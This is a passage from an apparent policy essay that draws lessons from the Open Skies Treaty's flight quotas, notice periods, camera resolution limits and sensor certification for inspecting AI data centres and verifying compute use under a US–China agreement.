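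Chinese attitudes may also be less fixed than the 2024 meeting suggested. An author interviewed by The Wire China toured AI institutes and technology companies in four Chinese cities and was surprised that people raised AI safety unprompted, because American officials had led him to expect otherwise. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thinks it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue. In September 2026 a column in Jewish World Review reported that the two governments had agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt, and suggested that they aim for "enough visibility" into each other's fears and precautions to limit suspicion.

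China Books Review's *Before parity* is more pessimistic about timing. It likens China's position to the Soviet Union's and argues that a credible conversation about control will have to wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. In the meantime, it suggests a narrower rule: when either country's model crosses a defined threshold beyond the current state of the art, others should have a period to catch up on their defences. For now, the rule would mostly bind the United States, which would give up some of its lead in return for a promise that China would do the same if it ever got ahead.

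## Equal rights to observe: quotas, territory and notice

President Bush revived Open Skies on 12 May 1989, in a speech at Texas A&M University. Gorbachev had promised glasnost, or openness, and Bush wanted to test the promise. He argued that Moscow would show its commitment to change by letting foreign aircraft photograph its whole territory. His administration also expected openness to make a military clash in Europe less likely, according to Amy Woolf's 2000 Congressional Research Service report, *The Open Skies Treaty*. The United States needed the photographs less than it had in 1955, because it now had satellites. Most European governments had none, so the flights would give them their first chance to collect this kind of information themselves.

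### The negotiations, 1989 to 1992

American officials first planned a deal between the two superpowers. The Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, pressed Bush to include both sides' allies, and Bush did so in the speech. In a history of the treaty for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Dunay, Krasznai, Spitzer and colleagues (2004) found that nobody had briefed the other NATO governments beforehand. In their first joint response, those governments promised little more than careful study.

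The United States wanted each alliance to observe the other, while France wanted every country to have its own observation rights. France argued that some members of the Warsaw Pact might be more eager to fly over the Soviet Union than over Western Europe. At first NATO mostly followed the American position.

The two alliances met in Ottawa in February 1990, three months after the Berlin Wall fell, but the foreign ministers were more interested in German reunification. Soviet negotiators wanted to close parts of their territory on national security grounds and to have the host country supply the aircraft. The conference ended without agreement on any major issue. A second round in Budapest that spring went slightly better, but there was still no treaty to sign in May, when the ministers had set aside two days for a ceremony. By then, France had clearly been right that Moscow's own allies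 mainly wanted to look at the Soviet Union.

Both sides gained a reason to continue the Open Skies talks in November 1990, when they signed a separate treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other conventional forces in Europe. The Soviet Union had already moved about 57,000 heavy weapons out of the area it covered, to places that the treaty's inspectors could not visit but Open Skies aircraft could fly over. Soviet strategists badly wanted to fly over the United States, and no other agreement would let them. The negotiators balanced access to Siberia against access to North America.

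Even so, the talks remained stuck until hardliners in Moscow tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. Soviet diplomats then became far more flexible. Negotiators met again in Vienna in September and began serious drafting in November. The Soviet Union dissolved in December, Russia took over its seat, and Belarus and Ukraine joined the talks in January 1992, two months before the signing. Dunay and his co-authors doubt that diplomatic skill alone could have broken the deadlock. This is a caution for anyone hoping to copy the treaty's rules for AI, because the rules came after the political change.

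### How the quotas worked

Under the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), each state has a passive quota, the number of observation flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may conduct. A state's active quota cannot exceed its passive quota, so a government that wants to observe others must be ready to accept at least as many flights over its own territory. Any two states have the right to conduct the same number of flights over each other.

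The United States has a passive quota of 42, and Russia and Belarus, which chose to count as one party, share another 42. An annex to the treaty, *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, gives 12 each to Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, and smaller numbers to the rest, down to 2 for Portugal. Larger countries generally accept more flights, but size isn't the only factor, since Canada and Germany have the same quota.

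The quota of 42 flights a year was the result of bargaining, and in the Congressional Research Service's account nobody calculated how many flights an observer would need to detect preparations for war. American defence and intelligence analysts had concluded that, with enough notice, the United States could host one flight a week without exposing anything sensitive. The United States therefore offered to accept 52 a year and asked the Soviet Union, which had more than twice as much land, to accept 110. The Soviet Union suggested 30 for each alliance, with no more than 15 over any one country. The United States then proposed 52 each, and the Soviet Union went up to 25 and, after the failed coup, to 52. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia argued that it was smaller than the Soviet Union had been and offered 40, and the two sides settled on 42.

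At first, the treaty required no state to accept more than 75 per cent of its passive quota, rounded down. For Russia and Belarus that meant 31 flights, because three quarters of 42 is 31.5, and for Germany it meant 9. The limit lasted beyond the first year, until the treaty came fully into operation at the start of 2006.

The annex also set out who would fly over whom in the first period. These are the flights to and from Russia and Belarus:

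| Country | Flights over Russia and Belarus | Flights by Russia and Belarus |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 4 |
| France | 3 | 3 |
| Germany | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 |
| Italy | 2 | 2 |
| Norway | 2 | 2 |
| Turkey | 2 | 2 |
| Belgium, Netherlands and Luxembourg | 1 | 2 |
| Denmark | 1 | 2 |
| Poland | 1 | 0 |
| Greece | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 26 |

The total of 28 is three short of the 31 flights that Russia and Belarus had to accept because, according to Dunay and colleagues, the negotiators kept two for Sweden and one for Finland, which they expected to join later. The United States had asked for as many flights as the rules allowed, but so many other countries wanted to fly over the same places that it received eight, plus one over Ukraine that it shared with Canada. Only Russia and Belarus, which counted as one party, asked to fly over the United States,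 and they asked for four flights. Equal rights therefore produced an unequal distribution of flights from the start, even though every country followed the rules.

Ten countries wanted to fly over Ukraine, but only nine flights were available, three quarters of its quota of 12. The United States shared one flight with Canada, and Italy shared another with Turkey, so all ten could take part. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, a shared flight counts as one active flight for each participating country, but only one passive flight for the country being observed.

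To stop a powerful state from taking all the flights over another, the treaty limits each state to half its own active quota or half the other's passive quota, whichever is smaller, rounded up. With full quotas, the United States could make at most 21 flights a year over Russia and Belarus, which left 21 for everybody else. Russia and Belarus could make at most 6 over Germany, half of Germany's 12. Norway, with a quota of 7, could make at most 4 over Russia. A state could give its flights to another only if the state being overflown agreed.

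The Open Skies Consultative Commission, the treaty's body in Vienna, divided the active quotas each year by consensus. Any member could therefore veto the timetable, which is how a dispute between Russia and Georgia stopped the flights in 2018.

### One mission from notice to departure

Suppose Canada wants to photograph air bases in western Russia and plans to land there at noon on a Thursday. It must notify Russia at least 72 hours ahead, by noon on Monday, and tell all the other members at the same time. The notice lists the airfield, the aircraft, the people on board and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. Russia has 24 hours to acknowledge it.

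The Canadians arrive on Thursday, and Russian officials check that the cameras are still covered. The officials may then inspect the aircraft, but must finish at least four hours before take-off. At 4 p.m. the Canadians hand over their mission plan, which gives the route, altitude and timing. Unless Russia agrees to an earlier start, the flight cannot begin until 24 hours later, at 4 p.m. on Friday. The Canadians would probably wait until Saturday morning, since states have flown these missions only in daylight.

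Russia has until 8 p.m. on Thursday to accept the plan or propose changes. It may propose changes only if the weather makes the flight unsafe, an airfield is out of use, or the plan breaks one of the treaty's rules, for example by exceeding the maximum distance. It may not refuse the plan because the route crosses a danger area. If the army is test-firing artillery there, Russia must explain the hazard and then either stop the firing or suggest another altitude, route or time. Any alternative must still let the Canadians observe every point they asked to see.

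If the two sides haven't agreed by midnight, eight hours after receiving the plan, Canada can cancel the flight without using up any of its quota. Russia can forbid a flight that doesn't comply with the treaty, but it must explain why in writing to every member within seven days. The American government's article-by-article analysis, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the treaty closes other loopholes. Air traffic controllers may divert the aircraft only because of circumstances beyond the host's control, so the host can't use them to keep the observers from seeing something. If an aircraft supplied by the host breaks down partway through, the observers choose whether the flight counts against their quota, and they can keep the pictures only if it does.

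The Canadians must finish their flight by noon on Monday, 96 hours after they were due to arrive, and normally leave within a day of finishing. They may fly straight or zigzag, but they may not circle over one place. They send every member a report on the flight within a week of leaving.

Russia knew from the first Monday that an observation team was coming, but it learned the route only on Thursday afternoon. The Congressional Research Service says both intervals were deliberate, because the first three days let a host suspend a sensitive exercise and the last day is too short to hide a large concentration of troops. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, says that 24 hours is enough to cover sensitive equipment. Spitzer considers the flights good for tracking changes at airfields, missile sites and barracks over months, but says they were never meant to catch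 activity that lasts only an afternoon.

### Any point on the map

The treaty's most radical provision allows a mission plan to cover any point in the observed country. Trial flights before the treaty came into force passed over the White House, the space shuttle's launch site and Russian missile silos. Observation flights also take priority over ordinary air traffic. One test flight over Frankfurt airport stopped all other flights there for about an hour and a half, and Dunay and colleagues thought nobody would want to repeat it.

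Distance is the main practical limit on observation flights. Each country designates airfields and sets a maximum flight distance from each, so that flights from these airfields can together reach its whole territory. A flight from Dulles airport near Washington could cover up to 4,900 kilometres.

Aircraft must also stay at least 10 kilometres from the border with any country outside the treaty. According to the American analysis, a neighbour that never agreed to the flights might otherwise blame the host for them, and the cameras would accidentally record much of the neighbour's territory. The host must still leave this border strip open to observation. The cameras photograph ground many kilometres to the side of the aircraft, so a base 5 kilometres from the border may appear in the pictures.

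Moscow accepted all this on the condition that a host could insist that observers use the host's aircraft, which negotiators called the taxi option. The Soviet military had feared that foreign aircraft would carry hidden sensors. The American and Soviet foreign ministers worked out the trade at Irkutsk in 1990, and the Soviet delegation formally accepted it in Vienna the next year. NATO would have preferred to use its own aircraft, but it thought full access was worth the concession. To stop hosts from supplying poor cameras, it also insisted that their aircraft carry every type of sensor the treaty allowed, working at full permitted strength, and that observers could inspect them.

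This was probably the cleverest bargain in the treaty. Soviet negotiators had asked for closed areas because they feared equipment they had not checked. Once the two sides treated access to territory and inspection of equipment as separate problems, the closed areas became unnecessary.

### Who flew over whom

Russia made the first official flight in August 2002 and the United States followed in December. Members had completed 1,500 flights by early October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). About a third were over Russia and Belarus, the Russian affairs website Riddle reports. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *What the United States loses by quitting the Open Skies treaty* gives a count by the researchers Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt of roughly 94 per cent over European states, including Russia, which means that very few flights crossed North America.

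This is partly because NATO members promised the American government, at its suggestion, that they would not fly over one another. Hungary and Romania had signed their own Open Skies agreement in 1991 and had to end it when they joined the alliance. Although negotiators had spent two years replacing a treaty between blocs with one between individual states, the members then flew much as two blocs would have.

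In 2017 Russia used its full quota of 42 flights, all over NATO states, including seven over the United States. NATO members and others made 42 flights over Russia and Belarus, 16 of them American. Spitzer puts the total for all members at around 100. BBC News' *US-Russia surveillance flights treaty under threat* reports 196 American flights over Russia between 2002 and 2016, about 14 a year, well below the 21 allowed. Some smaller countries rarely or never flew. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg took part by hosting foreign observers, because they valued the cooperation more than the pictures.

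The rule linking active and passive quotas protected Russia, which faced more than twenty countries that wanted to observe it and had no interest in observing one another. Together they could fly over it no more than 42 times, and it could always send out as many flights as it accepted. A country joining an agreement alone, against a coalition, would want the same guarantee.

### Inspecting AI data centres

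Proposals for AI inspections tend to favour international inspectors over rival governments. Daley's plan, from the previous section, uses a jointly controlled secretariat. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, looked for evidence in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They separated cases in which states inspect each other from those in which a new or existing organisation does the inspecting.

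In treaties between two countries, the states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, organisations supplied the inspectors 47 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent in the two-country treaties. The paper's explanation is that two governments can arrange visits between themselves, while a large group cannot easily coordinate hundreds of visits. A neutral inspector's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. The paper concludes that a worldwide AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, which would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services and send people to investigate anything unusual.

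This conclusion is firmer than the numbers justify. Organisations supplied the inspectors in slightly fewer than half of the multilateral cases, and the figures record what governments chose without measuring how well it worked. Open Skies is also an exception. Its 34 members formed 561 possible pairs, yet they managed with about 100 flights a year and a commission that met to divide them up. If the United States and China made an agreement on their own, almost every precedent in the database would support having the two governments inspect each other.

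They also argue that states hesitate to demand a special inspection when the suspect has a powerful friend, because the demand amounts to an accusation. They would therefore have unusual readings trigger inspections automatically. The Open Skies quota avoided the problem more simply, because a state never had to give a reason for a flight, so requesting one was not an accusation.

Suppose the United States has declared 40 large data centres, and China may visit 10 of them a year, chosen at random with no repeats. (The figures are invented.) Each site then has a 25 per cent chance of a visit in a given year. But if one site hosts a 90-day training run that breaks the agreement, and the visits are spread evenly over the year, only about 2.5 visits fall within those 90 days. The chance that one of them is to that site is 2.5 in 40, or about 6 per cent. For an even chance of catching the run,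 China would need 20 visits in 90 days, a rate of about 80 a year.

China could improve its odds without more visits by using other evidence to choose its targets, since observing states under Open Skies decided where to look. If electricity records or satellite pictures narrowed the search to five sites, the same 2.5 visits would give China about an even chance of finding the run. The visits would then confirm a suspicion that came from other sources, much as the United States used Open Skies pictures alongside its satellites.

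Records would help even when inspectors suspected nothing. If every site kept a log of its computing that nobody could secretly alter, a visit in December could uncover a run that ended in May. If all the year's visits took place after the run had finished, the logs would raise the chance of finding it from 6 per cent back to 25 per cent, because inspectors would no longer have to arrive during the run. An aerial photograph, by contrast, shows only what was there when the aircraft passed. The calculation assumes that the logs are accurate, and checking them may be harder than checking the chips.

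These odds apply only to declared sites. If inspectors can visit only the places on a list, a secret data centre has no chance of being inspected. Open Skies observers could fly over anything, whether or not it had been declared. An AI agreement would need a similar right to visit unlisted buildings, which would be harder to grant because a government controls its own airspace, while a data centre usually belongs to a company that rents it to many customers, who may object to foreign inspectors.

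Some of those customers might come from countries outside the agreement. The 10-kilometre rule was meant to limit accidental photography of such countries, but a shared building has no border to stay away from. An inspector would need some way to check one customer's computing without seeing another's.

The bargain over aircraft may be worth copying. A company that would never let a rival government's engineers plug their own devices into its machines might let them go anywhere in the building if they used the company's equipment. The engineers would then need the right to test that equipment, as observers did with Russian aircraft, because the company could have rigged it. Such a test would probably be less convincing for software than for a camera.

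Staffing the visits is also a problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons bodies earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A government could pay more, but the inspectors who best understood a training run could also learn the most from it.

### What equality would mean

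If China had only 20 large sites and also accepted 10 visits, the United States could see half of them each year while China saw a quarter of the American ones. To equalise coverage, the United States would have to accept 20 visits and make only 10. Washington made a similar argument in 1990, when it asked the Soviet Union, as the larger country, to accept 110 flights in return for 52. Moscow refused. Governments seem to find equal quotas easier to defend at home, even when one side sees more than the other.

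A quota based on the number of sites is also crude. If four of the 40 American sites held most of the country's AI chips, China would have good reason to focus on them. It could visit each of the four twice a year and have two visits left over. A quota based on chips or electricity would track AI activity more closely, but the two governments would first have to agree on how many chips each had or how much electricity each used.

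The rule that no state may use more than half of its flights over one country would work badly for AI. It made sense in Europe, where many countries had armies worth watching, but most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. If China had 12 visits and could use only 6 of them in the United States, it would have to use the rest in countries with much less to inspect. America's allies would not have this problem, because they could all send inspectors to China until it had received its full quota of visits.

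If NATO's behaviour is any guide, an AI agreement among ten countries could easily become one in which nine of them watch the tenth. If the tenth were China, it would still have the protection that Russia had under the Open Skies Treaty, because it could make as many visits as it received. But the other nine could divide their visits among themselves and share what they found.

### Notice, when the work can stop

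The Open Skies Treaty gave the host at least 96 hours' warning of a flight. Observers had to give notice at least 72 hours before they arrived, then submit their route at least 24 hours before takeoff. The drafters could allow this much warning because a country can't hide an armoured division in a day.

A developer can pause a training run to hide it from inspectors. Developers regularly save the state of a run so that they can restart it after a fault, and they can use the same saved state to resume a run they stopped on purpose. Suppose a company wants to hide a run and hears that inspectors will arrive in four days. It can stop the run, load something harmless onto the same chips and restart the run when the inspectors have gone. Even if the interruption lasts a week, a 90-day run finishes only about 8 per cent late.

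The company could also move the run. If the saved state takes up 10 terabytes, a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second would transfer it in about 13 minutes. But the company would still need a second data centre with enough suitable chips ready, which is expensive and hard to hide, so most developers would find it easier to stop the run.

Withholding the site's name until the last day, as Open Skies did with the flight route, would achieve little. The company could keep every run going until it learned which building the inspectors had chosen, then stop only the run in that building. To catch a run in progress, the inspectors would have to arrive within minutes of naming the site or already be there.

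States have accepted a permanent presence before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues begin with this case, but inspecting AI would be harder, because missiles are large and leave through a gate, while a model can be sent out over a cable.

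Continuous measurement is the other possibility. A data centre's electricity use would change noticeably if a large run stopped, and a drop before every inspection would attract attention, although a company could keep the chips busy with pointless calculations. International organisations use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other, according to the Uppsala figures. They run cameras and seals at nuclear sites around the clock. With continuous measurement, inspectors could visit to check the meters rather than to catch a violation in progress.

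Inspectors who gave several days' notice could still count hardware and compare it with what the country had declared, because nobody can move tens of thousands of chips, or the transformers and cooling equipment that serve them, in that time without leaving traces. Notice also has a legitimate purpose, as it did for the American analysts who thought they could accept a flight a week. A company could use the time to hide trade secrets unrelated to the agreement, but it could also hide a forbidden run with the same few commands.

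### Computing power abroad

The treaty defines territory as the land and waters over which a state exercises sovereignty. According to the American analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, for the United States this means the fifty states, the District of Columbia and its islands in the Pacific and the Caribbean, but not American bases in other countries. Soviet negotiators wanted flights over those bases too, including the ones in the Philippines, repeating a complaint Bulganin had made in 1955. The United States refused, and nobody could have promised that the Philippines would agree, so the Soviet side eventually dropped the demand. Riddle reports that the United States opened all its island territories to flights only in 2016, after repeated Russian requests, though the definition covered them.

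Bases abroad were a gap in the treaty, but a fairly visible one. Rented computing power would be a bigger gap in an AI agreement that copied the treaty's definition of territory. A developer in Beijing can train a model on chips in another country without sending anyone there, and under that definition the training would not count as taking place in China. Chinese laboratories have used American chips this way without importing them.

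American export law has started to regulate AI chips by who uses them as well as by where they are. A November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the chips never enter China.

Suppose a Chinese company trains a large model in a third country, and the United States wants to inspect the run under an agreement modelled on Open Skies. If the third country has not joined the agreement, American inspectors have no right to enter. If it has joined, the visit counts against its passive quota, even though it may know little about what the company is doing. China can truthfully say there is nothing to inspect on its territory. An American company that trained abroad would create the same problem for China.

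One solution would be to make each government responsible for runs that its companies order, wherever the chips are. The new American rule follows similar logic. China could then require a Chinese company to declare the run and hand over its records, but inspectors could not enter a building abroad unless its owner and the host country also agreed.

Open Skies offers a partial precedent in the joint quota of Russia and Belarus. Observers could fly over both countries on a single mission that counted as one flight. A country that rents a lot of computing power and the country that supplies it could form a similar group, so that inspectors could follow a computing run from one to the other without using up two visits. But the supplier would want something in return for opening its data centres on a customer's behalf, and a customer that wanted to hide its work would rent somewhere else.

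Washington could also try to solve the problem alone by making inspection a condition of the licences. That would cover only data centres that need American chips, and it would let the United States see more of Chinese computing than China could see of American computing. Washington would then have less reason to offer equal rights. The rule may also shrink the problem by pushing Chinese companies to train at home. An American licence for a foreign data centre would not cover that training, but inspectors with a right to visit Chinese territory could reach it.

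## Agreed instruments: limiting what the observer sees

The 1992 *Treaty on Open Skies* let observers photograph any point in a country from the air, but limited how much they could see. They could use only agreed types of equipment, and only down to an agreed level of detail.

The treaty measures detail by ground resolution, the smallest distance between two objects that an image can show as separate. *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) gives the limits as 30 cm for optical and video cameras, 50 cm for infrared cameras and 3 m for radar. Infrared cameras record heat, so they also work at night. Radar makes images from the echoes of its own radio signals, which pass through cloud.

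A battle tank is roughly 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide. This is how many squares it fills in each kind of image, if each square is as small as the treaty allows:

| Sensor | Limit | Squares covered by a tank |
|---|---|---|
| Optical and video cameras | 30 cm | about 23 by 12 |
| Infrared cameras | 50 cm | 14 by 7 |
| Radar | 3 m | about 2 by 1 |

When a tank covers 23 by 12 squares of an image, an analyst can tell it from a lorry and count the tanks in a row, but the tank's antenna is only a few centimetres wide and too small to make out. Spitzer writes that the negotiators wanted observers to identify vehicles, aircraft and buildings in general terms without learning technical details such as the shape of an antenna. An infrared image is coarser, but a vehicle with a warm engine stands out against cold ground. A tank is almost impossible to identify on radar, though a 50-metre bomber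 would stretch across about 17 squares. None of these instruments could show what was inside a closed hangar.

The negotiators had planned for observation day and night, in all weather, but more than 25 years later the members still used almost nothing except ordinary cameras, which need daylight. Spitzer reports that Germany, whose new aircraft arrived in 2019, was the first to fit a thermal infrared camera. Its resolution was 90 to 130 cm, though the treaty allowed much finer detail. In 2018 the US Congress barred officials from spending money on approving infrared or radar sensors unless the president certified that Russia was complying fully with the treaty.

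### Why the aircraft must not fly too low

The sharpness of a digital photograph depends on the altitude of the aircraft, the size of the camera's pixels and the focal length of the lens, which is how strongly it magnifies. One pixel covers a patch of ground whose width is

ground resolution = altitude × pixel size ÷ focal length

At 4,000 metres, each pixel of a camera with 6-micrometre pixels and an 80 mm lens covers a patch of ground 4,000 × 0.000006 ÷ 0.08 = 0.3 metres wide, exactly the treaty limit. At 3,000 metres, the patch would be 0.225 metres wide, which is sharper than the treaty permits. The aircraft must therefore stay at or above 4,000 metres when it uses this camera.

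The formula turns a limit on image sharpness into a minimum altitude, which an inspector on board can check from the instruments. The German aircraft's cameras have 4.6-micrometre pixels and lenses of up to 90 mm. With the longest lens, the formula gives a minimum altitude of 5,870 metres, which matches the figure Spitzer reports for the highest of the aircraft's three settings.

Under these rules, a more powerful lens doesn't produce a sharper picture, because the aircraft has to fly higher to use it. It can still help the observer photograph a wider strip, using several cameras mounted side by side. The Russian system has forty small cameras. It covers a strip just under 3 km wide from about 1,100 metres and around 12 km wide from about 6,600 metres, both at 30 cm resolution. The lower altitude is useful when the aircraft has to fly below clouds.

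Film has no pixels, so members needed a resolution test that would work for any camera. They put a target of black and white bars on the ground and photographed it from different heights. The resolution was the width of the narrowest bars that an analyst could tell apart. This let members check a camera's resolution without relying on claims by the manufacturer or the state that owned the aircraft.

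### Certification

No aircraft could make an observation flight until the members had certified it and its sensors, and every member had the right to take part in the certification. Spitzer describes a five-step process for digital cameras. The owner first made long test flights to find the altitude at which each camera reached a resolution of 30 cm. It then gave the other members documents on the cameras, the software and the test results, and demonstrated the procedures. A further meeting dealt with outstanding questions. At the certification event, the members confirmed the permitted altitudes, and every delegation present had to sign.

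Only one aircraft of each type had to be certified, provided the others carried identical sensors. To change a sensor, the owner had to give 90 days' notice and certify the new one. If a member later suspected that an aircraft's equipment differed from what had been certified, it could alert the other members and eventually take the matter to the Open Skies Consultative Commission.

Besides limiting the cameras, the treaty banned equipment for recording electronic signals, which an aircraft near a base could have used to listen to the base's radios and radars. Covers had to block the sensors on the way to and from the observed territory, and they could be removed only from outside the aircraft.

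The sensors also had to be commercially available to all members. This prevented a technically advanced state from using a camera that no other member could obtain. It also meant that a host could buy the same camera, fly it over its own bases and find out what a rival would see.

### From film to digital

The commercial rule limited the treaty to sensors available on the market, which in 1992 were mainly film cameras, mostly for black and white pictures. A German company presented a large digital mapping camera in 2000, and survey firms began to replace their film equipment. The commission could approve new technology without sending the treaty back to national parliaments, but only by consensus. Its working group on sensors started serious work on digital cameras in 2006, and the commission adopted rules for them in May 2010.

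Russia was the first to present a digital system, in 2013. A small Moscow company had built it from chips and lenses made for consumer cameras. The United States then took eight months longer than expected to sign the certification document. According to Spitzer, some American agencies suspected that the camera could gather too much information. They lost the argument to colleagues who said that 30 cm resolution from a digital camera was equivalent to 30 cm resolution from film, and the system flew its first mission in July 2014.

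Something similar happened in September 2018, when Russia presented two new aircraft with the same type of camera. Every delegation signed on 11 September except the American one, which signed 15 days later and gave no reason. The United States had itself been campaigning for digital cameras since 2005, under the slogan "faster, cheaper, better". Its own system was late, as the contract was issued only in 2016 and certification was still at least a year away in 2019.

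The winning argument was correct about sharpness, but the suspicious agencies had a point. The negotiators had limited only the resolution of the images, and two images with the same resolution can contain different amounts of information. The new cameras recorded colour, and a computer could compare their pictures directly. Some also recorded near-infrared light, in which living plants look different from cut ones, so an analyst can spot a vehicle hidden under cut branches.

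Every member had the same right to use digital cameras, but in practice Russia had flown them since 2014, while the United States left the treaty in 2020, at about the time it had expected to certify its own. By then the 30 cm limit also protected less than it once had, because images from the best commercial satellites were about as sharp.

### A limit that both sides can check

The camera limit worked well because the film never recorded the forbidden detail. Russia didn't have to trust Canadian analysts to ignore the antennas on its tanks, or worry about what they might do with the pictures ten years later. A bar target and an altimeter were enough to satisfy both sides that the camera met the limit.

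It also helped that the secret details were smaller than the objects the observers wanted to count. A camera can be sharp enough to show a tank but too coarse to show an antenna. An equivalent for AI would be a measurement that detects a large training run without revealing how the run works. Whether such a measurement exists is the main technical question for anyone who wants to copy Open Skies.

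Daley draws on research by two political scientists, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, on why arms control agreements are so rare. They argue that a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can expose the rival's weaknesses, which the observer could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when a state can't learn enough from outside and inspectors have to enter buildings where both permitted and forbidden work take place.

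A made-up example shows how this can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose a government will sign only if it would catch at least 60 per cent of violations, and the agreement is worth 40 units to it. The rival faces the same choice, and there are three possible levels of access:

| Access | Chance of catching a violation | Host's loss from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | 30% | 5 |
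| Also see electricity use and activity records | 70% | 20 |
| Also read the training code | 95% | 90 |

Counting chips detects too little cheating, and reading the code would harm the host more than the agreement would benefit it. Both governments can accept the middle level, checking activity records. But if the data centre also does military work, the records would reveal it, and the host's loss at this level might rise to 60. No level would then be acceptable to both governments, and they would fail to agree even though neither intends to cheat. An instrument that gave the same 70 per cent detection with a loss of 15 would make agreement possible again.

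In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so checking for underground tests required inspectors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have provided assurance, but they might also have spied. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

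Daley also draws on Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare weapons by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian technology and how closely the two are connected. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and is hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. This is partly why the treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspection system, though governments also quarrelled over export controls and their own defensive research.

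AI falls somewhere between the two. Thousands of chips in a building with its own substation are about as conspicuous as a silo, but what they are computing is harder to see, like the contents of the fermenter, because the same cluster may serve customers one day and an intelligence agency the next.

Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system itself would have to separate evidence of compliance from collateral information, which is anything an inspector learns beyond what the agreement was meant to show. An inspector's promise to ignore that information would not be enough. The inspected country would also need a way to check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this is possible for AI data centres when the opponent is a state.

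One reason for doubt is that harmless facts can reveal sensitive ones when combined. A daily count of busy chips reveals nothing about a model's design, but a year of these counts may show how often a laboratory starts experiments, how long they last and how often the hardware fails. Combining the counts with satellite pictures and job advertisements may reveal more, and better AI will extract more from the same stored records. The host therefore has to consider what a rival could infer later as well as now. If it responds by handing over less, the observer becomes less certain and asks for more access.

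### Records signed by the chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which reviews six approaches to monitoring large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The other three rely on instruments, so they are the ones to compare with the Open Skies cameras.

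The most informative instrument would be the chip itself. A manufacturer can build a secret key into a chip. When the chip starts up, it checks that its software is an approved version. It then logs its work, for example the number of operations and a fingerprint of the program (a short number calculated from the program file, which changes if anybody alters the file), and signs the log with the key. An observer who trusts the key can add up the logs from a whole data centre and check them against what the owner declared.

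Baker and colleagues think these records could ultimately have the smallest margin of error of any method. The information they reveal depends on which entries leave the building. The total number of operations is fairly safe to share, apart from the patterns that build up over time, but sharing the program would reveal what the owner wants to protect.

Versions of the technology are already common, because customers who rent computers want proof that nobody has tampered with them. Using it between rivals would be harder, because the observer would have to trust a chip that the other side holds and may have designed. China, for example, would be relying on American hardware to report accurately on American training runs. The commercial rule from Open Skies helps only partly, since buying the same chip does not show what is hidden among its billions of components. Baker and colleagues list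 scanning a finished chip and checking it against a published design as an unsolved problem. Such a check would do for chips roughly what the bar target did for cameras. They also warn that existing chips may be too insecure to use and might need replacing.

A perfect count of operations would also reveal less than it once seemed to. In an online post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that, according to Anthropic, most of its recent models had used no more than 10^26 operations, and often considerably less. Proposals for monitoring AI often assume that dangerous models need too much computing for anyone to hide or overlook. A reply on the same page pointed out that Anthropic's most capable models may have used more than 10^26. Even so, an agreement that required countries to report only runs above that number would miss many models that were close to the frontier when they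 came out. Daley had already cautioned that computing is a temporary stand-in for capability, because better methods get more from the same chips and some models improve by spending longer on each answer.

### Watching the cables

Other instruments would sit outside the chips, so that neither side had to trust the other's electronics. One draft design uses an optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre-optic cable into two identical beams and has no electronics that anyone could reprogram. Whenever data left the data centre, one beam would continue to its destination and the other would go to a computer that the observing country had supplied and both sides had sealed in.

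That computer could read everything passing through the cable, so the host would let it send out only fingerprints of the files and would check each fingerprint first. The observer would later pick some fingerprints and request an audit. In a sealed room in the data centre, computers belonging to both sides would repeat the calculation from the original question and the model, compare the results, and release only a verdict.

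If 1 per cent of the output broke the rules, the chance that 300 random audits would all miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Three hundred clean audits therefore give 95 per cent confidence that violations make up less than 1 per cent of the output, however large the data centre is.

The splitter monitors only the traffic leaving the data centre. This suits a rule about how people may use a finished model, because every answer has to leave the building. But a government worried about surprise wants to know what its rival is training, and the result of a training run can stay inside for months. Training is also hard to audit this way, because thousands of chips work together on one long calculation, and repeating part of it might occupy the whole data centre. Most of the parts already exist, but the system is still a draft.

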